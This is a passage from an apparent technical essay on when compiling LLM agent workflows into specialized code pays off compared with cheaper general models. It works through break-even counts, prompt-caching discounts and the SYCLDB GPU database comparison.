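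*C* also leaves out the cost of people's work. If a developer spends an hour, at $50, reviewing the artist workflow and writing its guards, the break-even count rises from 50 to about 22,500 runs, assuming no guard failures. But the workflow takes half a second, while the agent takes 46 seconds. If someone whose time is worth $20 an hour is waiting, each run saves another $0.25, and the break-even count falls to about 200. For requests this cheap, speed is a much better reason to specialize than saving on the model bill.

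### Improving the general system instead

The saving also depends on how expensive the general system is. If the price of every model fell by 90%, *C*, *a* and *r* would fall by the same proportion, so the basic break-even count for the artist workflow would stay at 50. But the saving on a thousand runs would drop from $2.22 to $0.22, and the break-even count with the hour of review included would rise to about 225,000.

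A change of this size had already happened in the experiment. Model providers charge less for text they have recently processed, and the agent sends mostly the same text at every step. This discount cut the agent's average cost per run from $0.0296 to $0.0026, which reduced the possible saving from compilation by a factor of eleven. The discount required no guards for alarms or songs.

Kabadzhov and colleagues directly compared specialization with a better general system. Their model-written GPU programs ran the 13 queries 7.4 times faster than HeavyDB, an established GPU database engine. Writing and tuning the programs took 4.2 hours and cost about $126. The researchers then worked out why the programs were fast and built the widely useful techniques into SYCLDB, a general engine. The most important technique was to run all of a query's steps in one pass over the data, instead of repeatedly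 writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back. This alone cut SYCLDB's total time from 604 to 230 milliseconds.

Another technique finds rows directly by their key, which works only if the keys are packed closely together. The improved SYCLDB checks the range of the keys when a query runs and uses an ordinary lookup table if they are too spread out. This direct lookup is a specialized path with an exact guard, but every suitable query can use it.

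With all the improvements, SYCLDB took 99 milliseconds and the specialized programs took 78, making them only 1.27 times faster. They saved 21 milliseconds per run of the whole set, so it would take about 720,000 runs to recover the 4.2 hours spent building them. SYCLDB also ran correctly on another manufacturer's GPU after the researchers changed one setting.

This comparison leaves out the human work that went into SYCLDB and covers only one benchmark of fairly similar queries. On ordinary processors, the gains from GenDB and Bespoke OLAP over DuckDB were much larger than 1.27. Kabadzhov and colleagues' explanation is that a good GPU engine already moves data about as fast as memory allows, so specialized code has little left to improve, while a general engine on an ordinary processor spends more of its time on work that specialized code can skip.

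An agent's developers could similarly use traces to find the most common functions and put their documentation in the agent's instructions. This would lengthen every prompt, but it would eliminate many of the lookups that *TraceCompiler* removes from its workflows, even when a request is new.
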